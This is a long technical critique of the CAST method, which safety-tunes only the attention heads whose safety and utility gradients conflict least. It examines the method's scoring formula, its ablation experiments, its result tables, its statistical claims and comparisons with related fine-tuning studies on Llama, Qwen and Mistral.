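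Suppose one head has a cosine of −0.2, a utility rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.3. Then $O$ is 0.6, $S$ is $e^{0.6} = 1.82$, and the conflict score is 1.09. Another head has a cosine of +0.2, a utility rank of 0.2 and a safety rank of 0.8. Its $O$ is 0.4, its $S$ is $e^{-0.6} = 0.55$, and its score is 0.22. The first head scores five times as high, mostly because of the ablation ranks, which contribute a factor of 3.3, while the gradients contribute a factor of 1.5.

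Cai and colleagues score all the heads, then divide them into four equal groups by score. They call the top quarter high-conflict heads and the bottom quarter low-conflict heads.

In one extension, they also trained key and value weights, which several heads share in models such as Llama-3.1-8B. For these shared weights, they combined the scores of the heads that use them instead of computing new gradients. This assumes that conflict in a head's query weights is a good guide to conflict in its key and value weights, although these do different jobs.

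### The maps and their cost

Cai and colleagues drew a heat map of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. In all three, high scores cluster at about layers 10 to 25, while the earliest and last layers generally score lower. Within a layer, a few heads stand out from their neighbours. These heads differ between models, so developers would have to score the heads again for each new model.

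They suggest that conflict is strongest in the layers responsible for complex reasoning, but did not test this. The band is also wide, since layers 10 to 25 make up half of Llama's 32 layers.

Ablation takes nearly all the time. On one Nvidia H800 GPU, with samples of 100, Cai and colleagues needed about 7 seconds per head for the utility test and a minute for the safety test, in which the model has to write full responses. At 67 seconds each, Llama's 1,024 heads take about 19 hours. The main experiments used samples of 500, which would take about four days if the time grows in proportion. This is manageable because developers can divide the heads among several GPUs and need to do the work only once per model.

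### Heads with no gradient conflict still get half marks

The table gives the mean of each quantity for each quarter of the heads, from highest to lowest. Cai and colleagues sorted the heads separately for each column, so a quarter does not contain the same heads in every column.

| Model | Gradient conflict, $O$ | Functional sensitivity, $S$ | Conflict score, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.63, 0.52, 0.45, 0.33 | 2.38, 1.86, 1.45, 1.13 | 1.27, 0.88, 0.67, 0.47 |
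| Qwen | 0.57, 0.51, 0.48, 0.41 | 2.38, 1.86, 1.45, 1.13 | 1.22, 0.91, 0.71, 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.61, 0.51, 0.45, 0.34 | 2.35, 1.85, 1.44, 1.12 | 1.21, 0.89, 0.68, 0.46 |

For Llama, the values of $O$ correspond to average cosines of −0.26, −0.04, +0.10 and +0.34. The gradients clearly oppose each other in only one quarter of the heads, are almost perpendicular in the next quarter, and tend to agree in the other half. The average cosine over all heads is slightly positive in each of the three models. The total gradient conflict could still be large if the opposed heads have the longest gradients, but the published figures don't include gradient lengths.

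This pattern agrees with the claim that conflict is confined to part of the model. But the conflict score reflects the pattern poorly, because a head with perpendicular gradients gets an $O$ of 0.5, half the maximum. Cai and colleagues describe the product as a soft gate that gives a high score only when gradient conflict and sensitivity coincide. For $O$ to work as a gate, it would have to be close to zero for heads without conflict.

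Suppose a head has a cosine of +0.2, a utility rank of 0.95 and a safety rank of 0.05. A small safety step at this head should slightly improve utility, yet the head's conflict score is 0.4 × 2.46 = 0.98. A head with a cosine of −0.6 and two equal ranks scores only 0.8. In Qwen, $O$ varies so little that the ablation ranks largely determine the order of the heads. The top quarter's mean $O$ is 1.4 times the bottom quarter's, compared with 2.1 times for $S$.

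An earlier method, *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023), avoids this problem by counting only clear conflicts. It trains an image-processing network on several tasks at once. At each training step, it counts, for each layer, the pairs of tasks whose gradients have a cosine below a chosen threshold. It then gives each task its own copy of the layers with the highest totals and retrains the network from scratch.

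On one benchmark, a slightly negative threshold worked better than zero or −0.15, because zero included many weak conflicts, some between tasks that helped each other, and −0.15 missed too many real ones. Choosing layers at random lowered accuracy in every run, which is good evidence that cosines can be used to identify useful places to intervene.

Shi and colleagues also added up conflicts over many training steps, whereas CAST measures them once, at the starting weights. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the set of high-conflict heads could change during long training. In the image networks, the set of high-conflict layers stayed mostly the same from early to late training. It would be useful to know whether the set of high-conflict attention heads is as stable during safety tuning.

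### Ablation is a poor substitute for gradient size

Cai and colleagues chose the cosine because it ignores gradient length, which varies between layers. They use $S$ to measure how much each head matters.

If the optimiser is Adam, ignoring the length of the safety gradient is partly justified, but the length of the utility gradient still matters. Adam rescales gradients so that large and small ones produce steps of similar size.

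$S$ can't fill this gap because removing a head is very different from slightly changing its query weights. Suppose a head gives 99.9 percent of its attention to one token and copies information that the model needs. Removing the head does great damage, but a small change to its query weights hardly alters where it attends, so training them may do little harm at first.

Subtracting the ranks loses information too. A head that matters for neither task might rank 0.05 on both, and a head that is vital to both might rank 0.95 on both. Each gets an $S$ of 1, although training the vital head seems much riskier.

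#### Removing a head can help

The absolute values do not show whether removing a head lowers or raises accuracy, and some removals raise it. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating a few chosen heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of the small model SmolLM3 from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on questions not used to choose them. The same approach raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 68.0 to 74.3 percent.

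CAST would give such heads high utility ranks, so it would tend to steer training away from them. That might be a reasonable precaution, since accuracy is clearly sensitive to these heads. But training a head that currently hurts accuracy risks less than training one the model relies on.

#### Ranks hide the size of an effect

A few heads can matter far more than all the others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K from 78.5 to 50.4 percent, while removing a second lowered it only to 47.8 percent. A percentile ranking of 1,024 heads doesn't show such differences in size, because it always places neighbouring heads about 0.001 apart, whether their effects differ by 25 points or by a tiny fraction of a point.

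The result also shows the risk of measuring utility only with MMLU. Removing that first head did not change the study's measure of general performance. A head can therefore be crucial for written mathematics and still rank low on a test of another ability.

Ranks can also magnify noise. With 500 questions, accuracy changes in steps of 0.2 points. Suppose removing a head changes the number of correct answers by between zero and five, with about 170 of Llama's heads at each value. A difference of one correct answer then changes a head's rank by 0.17 and its $S$ by almost 20 percent.

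Noise in the ranks of individual heads matters less when a method works with large groups of heads. *HydraHead* (2026), which identifies the heads a model needs to retrieve facts from long texts, found that the selected set was robust even though individual ranks were noisy. CAST trains hundreds of heads at a time, so misplacing a few near the boundary between groups should matter little.

#### Removing one head may change too little

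Reasoning is especially hard to measure one head at a time. *Thought Anchors* (2025) switched off 128 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads without significantly changing its accuracy on MATH problems, which was 64 percent. The margin of error was about eight points, but even switching off 256 heads caused only a small drop. With 512 heads off, accuracy fell to 28 percent when the heads had been identified as important to the reasoning and to 37 percent when they were chosen at random.

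Cai and colleagues acknowledge that removing one head often fails to break a chain of reasoning because the model has redundant heads, so $S$ can underestimate heads that matter for mathematics. Some of these may end up among the low-conflict heads, which CAST recommends training.

Ahmad and colleagues found a similar effect in judgements of whether statements are true. In three of their four models, two neurons carried the main signal. Slightly weakening both neurons' signals together affected later components more than the sum of the effects of weakening each one alone. When only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

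### Published sensitivities that do not fit the formula

The published values of $S$ do not match the formula as printed. Percentile ranks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the utility ranks and the safety ranks both average 0.5. The differences between them must therefore average zero, with negative differences balancing positive ones, so many heads should have an $S$ below 1. But in all three models, even the lowest quarter of heads has a mean $S$ above 1.

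The published values closely match $e$ raised to the power of a single evenly spread rank. This can be checked by calculating the mean for each quarter of the heads:

| Source of $S$ | Highest quarter | Second | Third | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, Llama and Qwen | 2.38 | 1.86 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| $e$ to the power of one evenly spread rank | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| $e$ to the power of the difference between two unrelated ranks | 1.72 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

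Llama and Qwen also have the same values to two decimal places. If $S$ came from the difference between two ranks, its spread would depend on how closely the utility and safety effects are related in each model, so this match would be a surprising coincidence.

Tied ranks could explain the values. If removing any one head left the refusal rate unchanged, all the heads would tie on safety. Some ranking methods would then give them all a safety rank of zero, so $S$ would depend only on the utility rank. In that case the slow safety test would have been unnecessary, and skipping it would cut the diagnosis of Llama from 19 hours to two.

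This could plausibly happen in a model that refuses nearly every direct request. It is less likely in Mistral, which was much less safe than Llama before tuning. Yet Mistral's values are almost the same as Llama's.

A more likely explanation is that Cai and colleagues ranked the differences again before taking the exponential. This would keep the heads in the same order by $S$ but change how much $S$ affects the product. In the worked example, if the two original ranks are unrelated across heads, the differences of 0.6 and −0.6 would become ranks of 0.92 and 0.08. The conflict scores would then be 1.51 and 0.43 instead of 1.09 and 0.22, so the first head would score 3.5 times as high as the second instead of five times. The paper gives an address for its code, which should show the actual calculation.

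The conflict scores appear to use the published values of $S$, wherever those values came from. In Llama, $O$ averages 0.48 over all heads and $S$ averages 1.71. The product of these means is 0.82, the same as the mean conflict score. The printed formula would give a mean of only about 0.52 if the ranks were unrelated.

The match also shows that gradient conflict and sensitivity are at most weakly correlated, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. So heads that matter more for utility are not much more likely to have opposing gradients. The result is the same for the other two models.

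### Whether the scores are concentrated in a few heads

Cai and colleagues call the conflict map "remarkably sparse" and write that the vast majority of heads are in the low-conflict zone. But by their own definition, the high-conflict and low-conflict zones each contain a quarter of the heads. Any ranking has a top quarter, so the existence of a high-conflict zone is not evidence that conflict is concentrated in those heads.

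The top quarter of Llama's heads averages eight heads per layer. If these heads were all in layers 10 to 25, they would make up half the heads in those layers. CAST therefore trains a much larger group of heads as high-conflict than the few per layer that stand out on the map.

The mean scores also decline gradually, with each quarter's mean roughly 70 to 75 percent of the one before. The top quarter of Llama's heads accounts for 39 percent of the total score, compared with 25 percent if all heads scored the same. Most of that difference comes from the way the score is built, because the published values of $S$ alone would give the top quarter 35 percent if every head had the same $O$.

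This would happen in any model, because percentile ranks are evenly spread by construction. $S$ would have the same distribution whether ten heads mattered for utility or hundreds did, so we can't tell from the scores whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few heads. A fixed threshold would be more informative. *HydraHead*, for example, counts a head as critical only if its measured effect is at least 0.01, so the number of critical heads can be small or large.

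Comparing the scores with a case where there should be no effect would also help. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) points out that a ranking of 1,600 heads "always has a top", even if it reflects the measuring procedure rather than the model's decisions. The study measured the heads' importance at control points unrelated to the decisions of interest. A standard significance test still found an effect there for 591 heads, when it should have found almost none. Subtracting each head's importance at the control points corrected for this, and the ten heads that had ranked highest kept their places.

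Cai and colleagues report no such control for the conflict map. Their MMLU prompts require a single-letter answer, while a refusal is a sentence, so the scores could partly reflect this difference in format rather than a conflict between safety and knowledge. To test this, the refusals in the safety sample could be replaced with another fixed reply, such as a greeting, and the gradients computed again. Finding conflict in the same heads would suggest that format accounts for part of the scores.

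## Experiments that train only high-conflict or only low-conflict heads

The conflict scores only rank heads. To test whether training the highest-ranked ones causes the loss of capability, Cai and colleagues safety-tuned the same models repeatedly, training a different group of heads each time. Training low-conflict heads preserved more capability than training high-conflict heads in all three models. But training a random quarter of the heads also avoided most of the loss from full tuning.

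### How the comparison works

The training data were 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They were split equally among the dataset's four types: harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without jailbreak wording. Even the plainly worded harmless prompts resemble harmful requests (one asks how to avoid bacteria in raw sushi). GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, not the models being trained. Xie and colleagues found safety training much less damaging when models learn from data in their own words.

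Every run made one pass over these examples, with rank-32 updates to query weights and a learning rate of 0.0001. Only the choice of heads differed between runs. Cai and colleagues trained all the heads, a random quarter of them, or one of the four quarters of the conflict ranking. They say the results are averages over three random seeds.

Average utility covers four tests. MMLU and CSQA (common-sense questions) are multiple-choice tests that the model answers with a single letter. GSM8K and MATH require written solutions, and Cai and colleagues used 500 problems from each. Average safety is the share of responses that a classifier judges harmless, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts: 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, 754 prompts from WildGuard and 1,405 from DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found online.

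| Heads trained | Llama utility | Llama safety | Qwen utility | Qwen safety | Mistral utility | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |

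Cai and colleagues summarise each run with a utility cost ratio, the utility lost per point of safety gained. For Llama's low-conflict heads, it is

$$\frac{66.10-61.34}{92.62-67.22} = \frac{4.76}{25.40} = 0.19$$

The same calculation for the other runs gives:

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Random quarter | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| High-conflict quarter | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
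| Low-conflict quarter | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Tuning low-conflict heads gives the best ratio in every model. Because the runs ended at different levels of safety, the ratio is a fair comparison only if utility falls in proportion to safety gains. Cai and colleagues' claim that low-conflict tuning matches or exceeds the safety of full tuning holds only for Llama. Full tuning made Qwen 7 points and Mistral 8 points safer than low-conflict tuning did. On WildJailbreak's own test prompts, Mistral gave harmless responses 82 percent of the time after full tuning and 54 percent after low-conflict tuning. Nobody knows how much utility Mistral would have lost if its low-conflict heads had been trained long enough to close that gap.

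The safety scores also don't measure over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Cai and colleagues give examples of over-refusal but do not measure it. WildJailbreak includes a suitable test set of 250 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained on all four types of example refused 1.6 percent of these prompts, while one trained on the harmful types alone refused 54.4 percent. CAST trains on all four types, so its over-refusal may be mild, but confirming this would require a refusal rate for each group of heads.

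### How much the choice of heads adds

Low-conflict tuning trains a quarter as many heads as full tuning and chooses them by conflict score. Comparing it with tuning a random quarter of the heads separates the effect of choosing by score from the effect of training fewer heads.

| Gain in average utility | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training a random quarter instead of all heads | 21.0 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
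| From choosing low-conflict heads instead of random ones | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Training fewer heads accounts for 86 percent of the total gain on Llama, 88 percent on Qwen and 74 percent on Mistral. On Qwen, training the low-conflict heads also improved safety more than training random heads, so choosing them was clearly better. On Llama and Mistral, it improved safety slightly less, so some of the advantage in utility may come from the model having learned less about safety.

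Training all of Llama's high-conflict heads and nothing else gave a utility of 56.0, which is 19 points better than full tuning and less than two points worse than training a random quarter of the heads. This result counts against one possible explanation for why the random quarter works well, which is that it leaves out most of the high-conflict heads, since on average only a quarter of its heads are high-conflict.

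The reply is more plausible for the other two models. Training only the high-conflict quarter of heads gave Qwen a score 15.6 points lower than training a random quarter, and Mistral a score 11.6 points lower. Mistral even did worse than with full tuning. A bad choice of heads can therefore do a lot of damage, even though the best choice is only a little better than a random one.

The small advantage over random heads also comes from different tests in different models. On Qwen, it comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where the model scored 83.8 after training low-conflict heads and 71.4 after training random ones, while random heads gave slightly better results on MATH. On Mistral, the advantage comes from the two multiple-choice tests, and random heads gave slightly better results on both mathematics tests. Only Llama did better with low-conflict heads on all four tests. If low-conflict heads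 were generally safer to train, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

### Particular heads or the size of the update

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of heads they trained in Llama, adding a quarter of the heads at a time from either end of the ranking. If a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss, freezing that group should prevent most of it, while freezing the low-conflict group should make little difference.

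The table compares the actual loss of utility with the loss we would expect if each quarter of the heads lowered utility by the same amount when trained with other quarters as when trained alone. Training each quarter separately lowered utility by 10.1, 8.8, 7.4 and 4.8 points, from highest conflict to lowest.

| Heads trained in Llama | Average utility | Actual loss | Sum of separate losses | Average safety |
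|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-conflict half | 54.78 | 11.3 | 18.9 | 94.5 |
| Low-conflict half | 57.93 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 92.2 |
| All but the high-conflict quarter | 55.97 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 95.1 |
| All but the low-conflict quarter | 57.83 | 8.3 | 26.3 | 94.7 |
| All | 36.78 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 90.6 |

Training everything left utility at 36.8. Freezing the high-conflict quarter of heads during training raised utility by 19 points, and freezing the supposedly harmless low-conflict quarter instead raised it by 21, to 57.8. These results contradict the claim that utility falls mainly because training changes high-conflict heads.

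The number of heads trained doesn't explain the losses well either. Training three-quarters of the heads did about as much damage as training one quarter, but training all of them caused a collapse. Safety also fell, by about 4 points, which doesn't fit Cai and colleagues' claim that updating every head triggers the worst conflict between safety and utility. Such a conflict should raise safety as utility falls. It seems more likely that the training run damaged the model generally.

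A threshold could produce this pattern. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), fine-tuning with a learning rate above a critical value degraded models catastrophically, mostly on tests that require written output, such as mathematics and code. Llama's losses were similar. It scored 62 or 73 on GSM8K when three-quarters of its heads were trained, depending on which quarter stayed frozen, but only 21 when all of them were trained. Its MMLU score fell by only 5 to 7 points.

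Training more heads at the same learning rate makes the whole update larger. If each head moves about as far as it would otherwise, training four times as many heads doubles the length of the combined update, because length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The number of pairs of heads that change together grows sixteenfold, from about 33,000 to 524,000. The cross terms between heads may therefore matter only when nearly all the heads are training.

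Redundancy could have a similar effect. If several groups of heads can each support written reasoning, Llama may keep that ability as long as any one group stays intact.

Several other studies link forgetting to the size of an update rather than its location:

- *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound in which the forgetting at each step depends on the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. On this account, unfamiliar responses such as GPT-3.5's would be risky at the start of training, when the model still finds them improbable.
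- *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low learning rates tend to preserve the original model's features and capabilities.
- *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes forgetting to updates that shift the model's outputs further on the new task.

The experiments lack a control that tunes the full model at a lower learning rate. If that made Llama as safe as low-conflict tuning did, with as little loss of utility, developers would not need to choose which heads to train. However, a lower rate may limit how well the model learns the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, models trained at lower rates did not fully match the new-task gains of models trained at higher rates, even with an extra pass over the data.

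Mixing general training data with the safety data could also have prevented much of the loss. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 300,000 general instructions, with and without 200,000 WildJailbreak examples. Adding the safety examples cut the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench test from 59.1 to 3.1 percent. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 75.9 to 74.6 percent, and its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, rose. Neither test focuses on written mathematics, but the result suggests that the severe losses in CAST's full tuning come partly from training on safety data alone.

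### Testing the claim that the scores predict the loss

Cai and colleagues report that the conflict score "accurately predicts performance drops". As evidence, they compare each quarter's mean score with its utility cost ratio. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, is 0.95 for Llama and Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen.

Each correlation comes from only four points. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, the probability density of the correlation $r$ in a sample of $n$ points is

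$$f(r) \propto (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

With four points, the exponent is zero and every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of getting a correlation at least as strong as $r$, in either direction, is therefore simply

$$p = 1-|r|$$

A correlation of 0.95 has a p-value of 0.05, at the usual threshold for significance, and a correlation of 0.73 has a p-value of 0.27. Combining the three models' p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes they are independent, gives about 0.02. This is moderate evidence of a relationship, but far too little to show that the predictions are accurate.

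The evidence is much stronger for MMLU alone. In all three models, accuracy on MMLU rose at each step from the highest-conflict quarter of heads to the lowest. Four groups can come in 24 orders, so if the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of getting the predicted order in all three models would be 1 in 13,824. However, Cai and colleagues also used MMLU questions to calculate the scores, so the ranking works well for the ability it measures but may not work for others.

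On written mathematics it usually doesn't. The table shows GSM8K scores after training each quarter.

| Quarter trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 68.8 | 36.2 | 19.0 |
| Second highest | 69.3 | 30.0 | 18.2 |
| Second lowest | 74.3 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| Lowest conflict | 77.2 | 83.8 | 18.8 |

In Llama, the losses follow the heads' conflict ranking. In Mistral, they are the same whichever quarter of the heads is trained. In Qwen, training any one of three of the four quarters does almost equal damage, so the harmful heads are hardly a small group.

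Cai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with heads ranked only by the angle between their gradients, without the ablation measure. Training the quarter of heads with the least gradient conflict gave a utility of 60.5 on Llama, 73.8 on Qwen and 33.1 on Mistral, all within a point of the results for the full score. Safety was 2 to 3 points higher on Llama and Mistral but 5 points lower on Qwen. Since ablation takes up nearly all the scoring time, a developer might reasonably skip it.

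Ranking heads by functional sensitivity alone was less reliable than using the full score. It worked about as well on Llama, but on Qwen, training the quarter of heads it ranked as safest to train gave a utility of only 53.6.

### Results that change with the calibration questions

Cai and colleagues also recalculated the scores with 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, and then with 100 GSM8K problems. They trained each new set of quarters on the same safety data. The table lists average utility.

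| Quarter trained | Llama, 100 MMLU | Llama, 100 GSM8K | Qwen, 100 MMLU | Qwen, 100 GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 55.61 | 59.42 | 73.89 | 73.05 |
| Second highest | 57.94 | 58.42 | 64.94 | 76.00 |
| Second lowest | 59.05 | 62.05 | 72.73 | 61.19 |
| Lowest conflict | 63.18 | 54.71 | 74.71 | 72.56 |

When the heads are ranked using a new, smaller sample of 100 MMLU questions, Llama's utility still rises steadily as the conflict of the trained heads falls, and the low-conflict heads do best on all four tests. This is some of the best evidence for CAST, because the ranking still predicted utility when it came from a different sample.

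In Qwen, however, training the highest-conflict and lowest-conflict quarters of heads gives nearly the same utility, 73.9 and 74.7. Training the high-conflict quarter also gives much more safety, 84.6 compared with 75.8, so the two groups have almost the same utility cost ratio, 0.11 and 0.12. With 500 questions, the same comparison had produced an 18-point gap in utility. Cai and colleagues call the diagnosis robust to the smaller sample because the low-conflict quarter still has the higher utility, but the gap that made the diagnosis useful has almost disappeared.

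The pattern changed again when heads were ranked by conflict scores based on GSM8K. Training Llama's lowest-conflict quarter of heads now gave the worst result, a GSM8K score of 63.4, compared with 83.4 for the second-lowest quarter. Calibrating on mathematics therefore failed to identify heads that could be trained without harming mathematics. Cai and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the best heads to train lie in the middle of the ranking. They attribute this to ablation underrating heads that support reasoning but have backups. That may be right for Llama, but Qwen's results go up, down and up again, which is hard to describe as an inverted U.

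#### Llama is stable and Qwen is not

Every ranking divides the same heads into four quarters. If each head did a fixed amount of damage, the average over the quarters would be similar for any ranking. The averages on Llama are similar, at 58.3 for the ranking that uses 500 MMLU questions, 58.9 for the one that uses 100, and 58.7 for the one that uses GSM8K. The random quarter's score of 57.8 is close to all three.

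On Qwen, the averages are 58.7, 71.6 and 70.7. The random quarter scored 70.5 in the original experiment, although about three-quarters of its heads would have come from groups that scored only 53 to 55. Qwen's results therefore depend on something other than a fixed amount of damage per head.

Qwen may switch between two ways of answering, writing out the steps or giving only the answer. Cai and colleagues show a fully tuned model answering a word problem about frogs with just the number 66. The low-conflict version wrote out the steps and got the correct answer, 81. Qwen's GSM8K scores tend to be either around 30 or above 70, which suggests that each run either kept or lost the habit of writing out steps. Its scores on MMLU, where the answer is only a letter, stayed within about three points of the original throughout the main experiments. Small differences between runs could tip the model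 from one habit to the other, in which case a 40-point difference between two groups of heads would be weak evidence about the heads themselves.

Repeated runs would show how often this happens, but the published averages have no measure of spread, and some may come from single runs. With 500 problems, the score from a single run is always a multiple of 0.2 percent, while the average of three runs is such a multiple about a third of the time. In the main results, all six mathematics scores for low-conflict heads are multiples of 0.2, as are all six for full tuning. Six three-run averages would all be multiples of 0.2 only about once in 729 times. For the random quarter, two of the six scores are multiples, as expected for three-run averages. All the new mathematics scores in the calibration and budget tests are also multiples of 0.2, so these results probably come from single runs.

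### Other training methods, weights and models

#### Combining CAST with PCGrad

PCGrad, which removes the part of a safety step that opposes utility, narrows the differences between groups of heads. On Llama, it raised utility to 59.7 for full tuning, 62.0 for the high-conflict quarter and 64.8 for the low-conflict quarter, all with safety of about 90. The high-conflict heads now did better than full tuning on both utility and safety, and they also did better than random heads. Correcting their gradients apparently removed most of their disadvantage.

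On Qwen, low-conflict tuning scored 3 points higher on safety than full tuning, with almost the same utility (74.2 and 74.1). When random heads were tuned, utility was 70.5 without the correction and 57.7 with it. The correction is meant to protect utility, so this drop is hard to explain unless Qwen's results vary a great deal from run to run.

On Mistral, full tuning with PCGrad had the highest utility, 38.6, above the original model's 35.5. Its safety was 58.9, compared with 65.4 for training only the low-conflict heads. Neither option was better on both measures, although Cai and colleagues write that CAST with PCGrad dominates the alternatives in all three models. The utility gains over the original model come from the multiple-choice tests. PCGrad uses MMLU questions as its reference, so Mistral may simply have become better at answering with a letter.

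#### Key and value weights

Training key and value weights reduced Llama's utility far more than training query weights. Utility fell to 45.6 when Cai and colleagues trained the low-conflict key and value groups, 24.4 when they trained all the groups, and 19.0 when they trained the high-conflict groups. Even the low-conflict run lost 20 points, compared with less than 5 for the low-conflict query weights. The type of weight mattered more than the choice of heads. Value weights determine what a head copies, so changing them may directly corrupt information that later layers need.

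Qwen lost less utility, scoring 68.2, 66.0 and 60.1 in the same order, with almost equal safety. On Mistral, full tuning preserved more utility than low-conflict tuning (32.8 vs. 24.3) but scored much lower on safety (61.8 vs. 75.3). Full tuning also had a better utility cost ratio (0.23 vs. 0.44). Cai and colleagues nevertheless report that low-conflict tuning consistently outperforms full tuning.

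#### Preference training

With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, training only the low-conflict heads gave better utility and safety than full tuning in both Llama and Qwen. Llama scored 63.4 on utility, compared with 59.4 for full tuning, and 85.8 on safety, compared with 80.8. Qwen scored 69.2 on safety, compared with 64.7, and lost no utility with either method. It is surprising that training fewer heads produced more safety, and testing full tuning at a lower learning rate might have been informative here too.

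The Mistral result is unusable because six of the seven test scores in its low-conflict row match those from the earlier supervised fine-tuning experiment to two decimal places. Two different training methods would almost never produce this many identical scores, so the match is probably a copying error.

#### A larger model

Cai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its utility was 73.1 before training, 66.9 after full tuning, 68.6 after high-conflict tuning and 71.7 after low-conflict tuning. Safety rose from 77.9 to between 84.9 and 86.6. The utility scores are in the order CAST predicts. Utility was 3.1 points higher after tuning low-conflict heads than after tuning high-conflict ones, a larger gap than the 1.7 points between tuning only the high-conflict quarter and full tuning.

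This is encouraging because the larger model also kept most of its ability in written mathematics, avoiding the erratic collapses of the smaller Qwen. But neither this experiment nor those on DPO and on key and value weights included a control that trained a random quarter of the heads. Without one, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the score and how much from training fewer heads. Cai and colleagues mention that early results for the MLPs also show localised conflict, but they give no figures.

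### Choosing heads by the length of their gradients

A study from outside safety research provides several of the controls that CAST lacks. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind *Recon*) used reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, coding and following instructions. They ranked heads only by the length of the task gradient, whereas CAST uses only gradient direction.

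Gradient length is used because heads with long gradients learn the task fastest, at least at first. When training follows the gradient in very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient over the trainable heads.

The table gives percentage accuracy on problems of the same kind as the training problems. The mathematics and instruction problems were new, but the coding test reused the training problems and checked the answers more strictly.

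| Model and task | Before | Half with longest gradients | Half with shortest gradients | Random half | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
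| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Training the half of the heads with the largest gradients beat training the half with the smallest in every case, and beat training a random half in five of six cases. Its average advantage over random heads was between 2 and 3 points, similar to CAST's. The choice of heads clearly matters, but a random selection again does fairly well.

Shi and colleagues tested whether heads with short gradients just needed larger steps. Raising their learning rate helped in some cases but generally did not close the gap. They also trained the best or worst half of the heads within each layer, so that every layer had the same number of trainable heads. On instructions, the gap between the halves shrank from 10.3 to 3.8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.2 to 2.3 in Qwen3-4B, so most of the gap in those two models had come from the choice of layers. In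 Mistral-7B, it grew from 16 to 23 points. CAST has no such control. Because high-conflict heads cluster in the middle and later layers, some of the damage from training them could come from concentrating the changes there.

After several hundred training steps, between 72 and 95 percent of the heads that started in the top half of the rankings were still there, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This stability makes it more plausible that a single measurement before training is enough, though stable gradient lengths do not guarantee stable angles. The rankings for different tasks were also very similar, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.96, so the heads that learn mathematics fastest are largely the ones that learn coding fastest. If refusal follows the same pattern, the heads best suited to learning it may also be the ones where other abilities are easiest to disturb.

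#### Keeping an old skill while learning a new one

Shi and colleagues also trained models on one task and then another, which is closer to the problem of safety tuning. Let $g_s$ and $g_u$ be the gradients of the new and old tasks over the trainable heads. In very small steps, the loss on the new task falls at a rate of $\|g_s\|^2$, and the loss on the old task changes at a rate of at most $\|g_u\|\,\|g_s\|$. The damage per unit of progress is therefore at most

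$$\frac{\|g_u\|\,\|g_s\|}{\|g_s\|^2} = \frac{\|g_u\|}{\|g_s\|}$$

If the new task's gradient has length 2 and the old task's has length 0.5, each unit of progress on the new task raises the old loss by at most 0.25, whatever the angle between the gradients. The best heads to train are those that matter a lot for the new task and little for the old one. The ablation step in CAST is meant to find such heads, but the ratio of the two gradient lengths needs only the gradients that CAST already computes.

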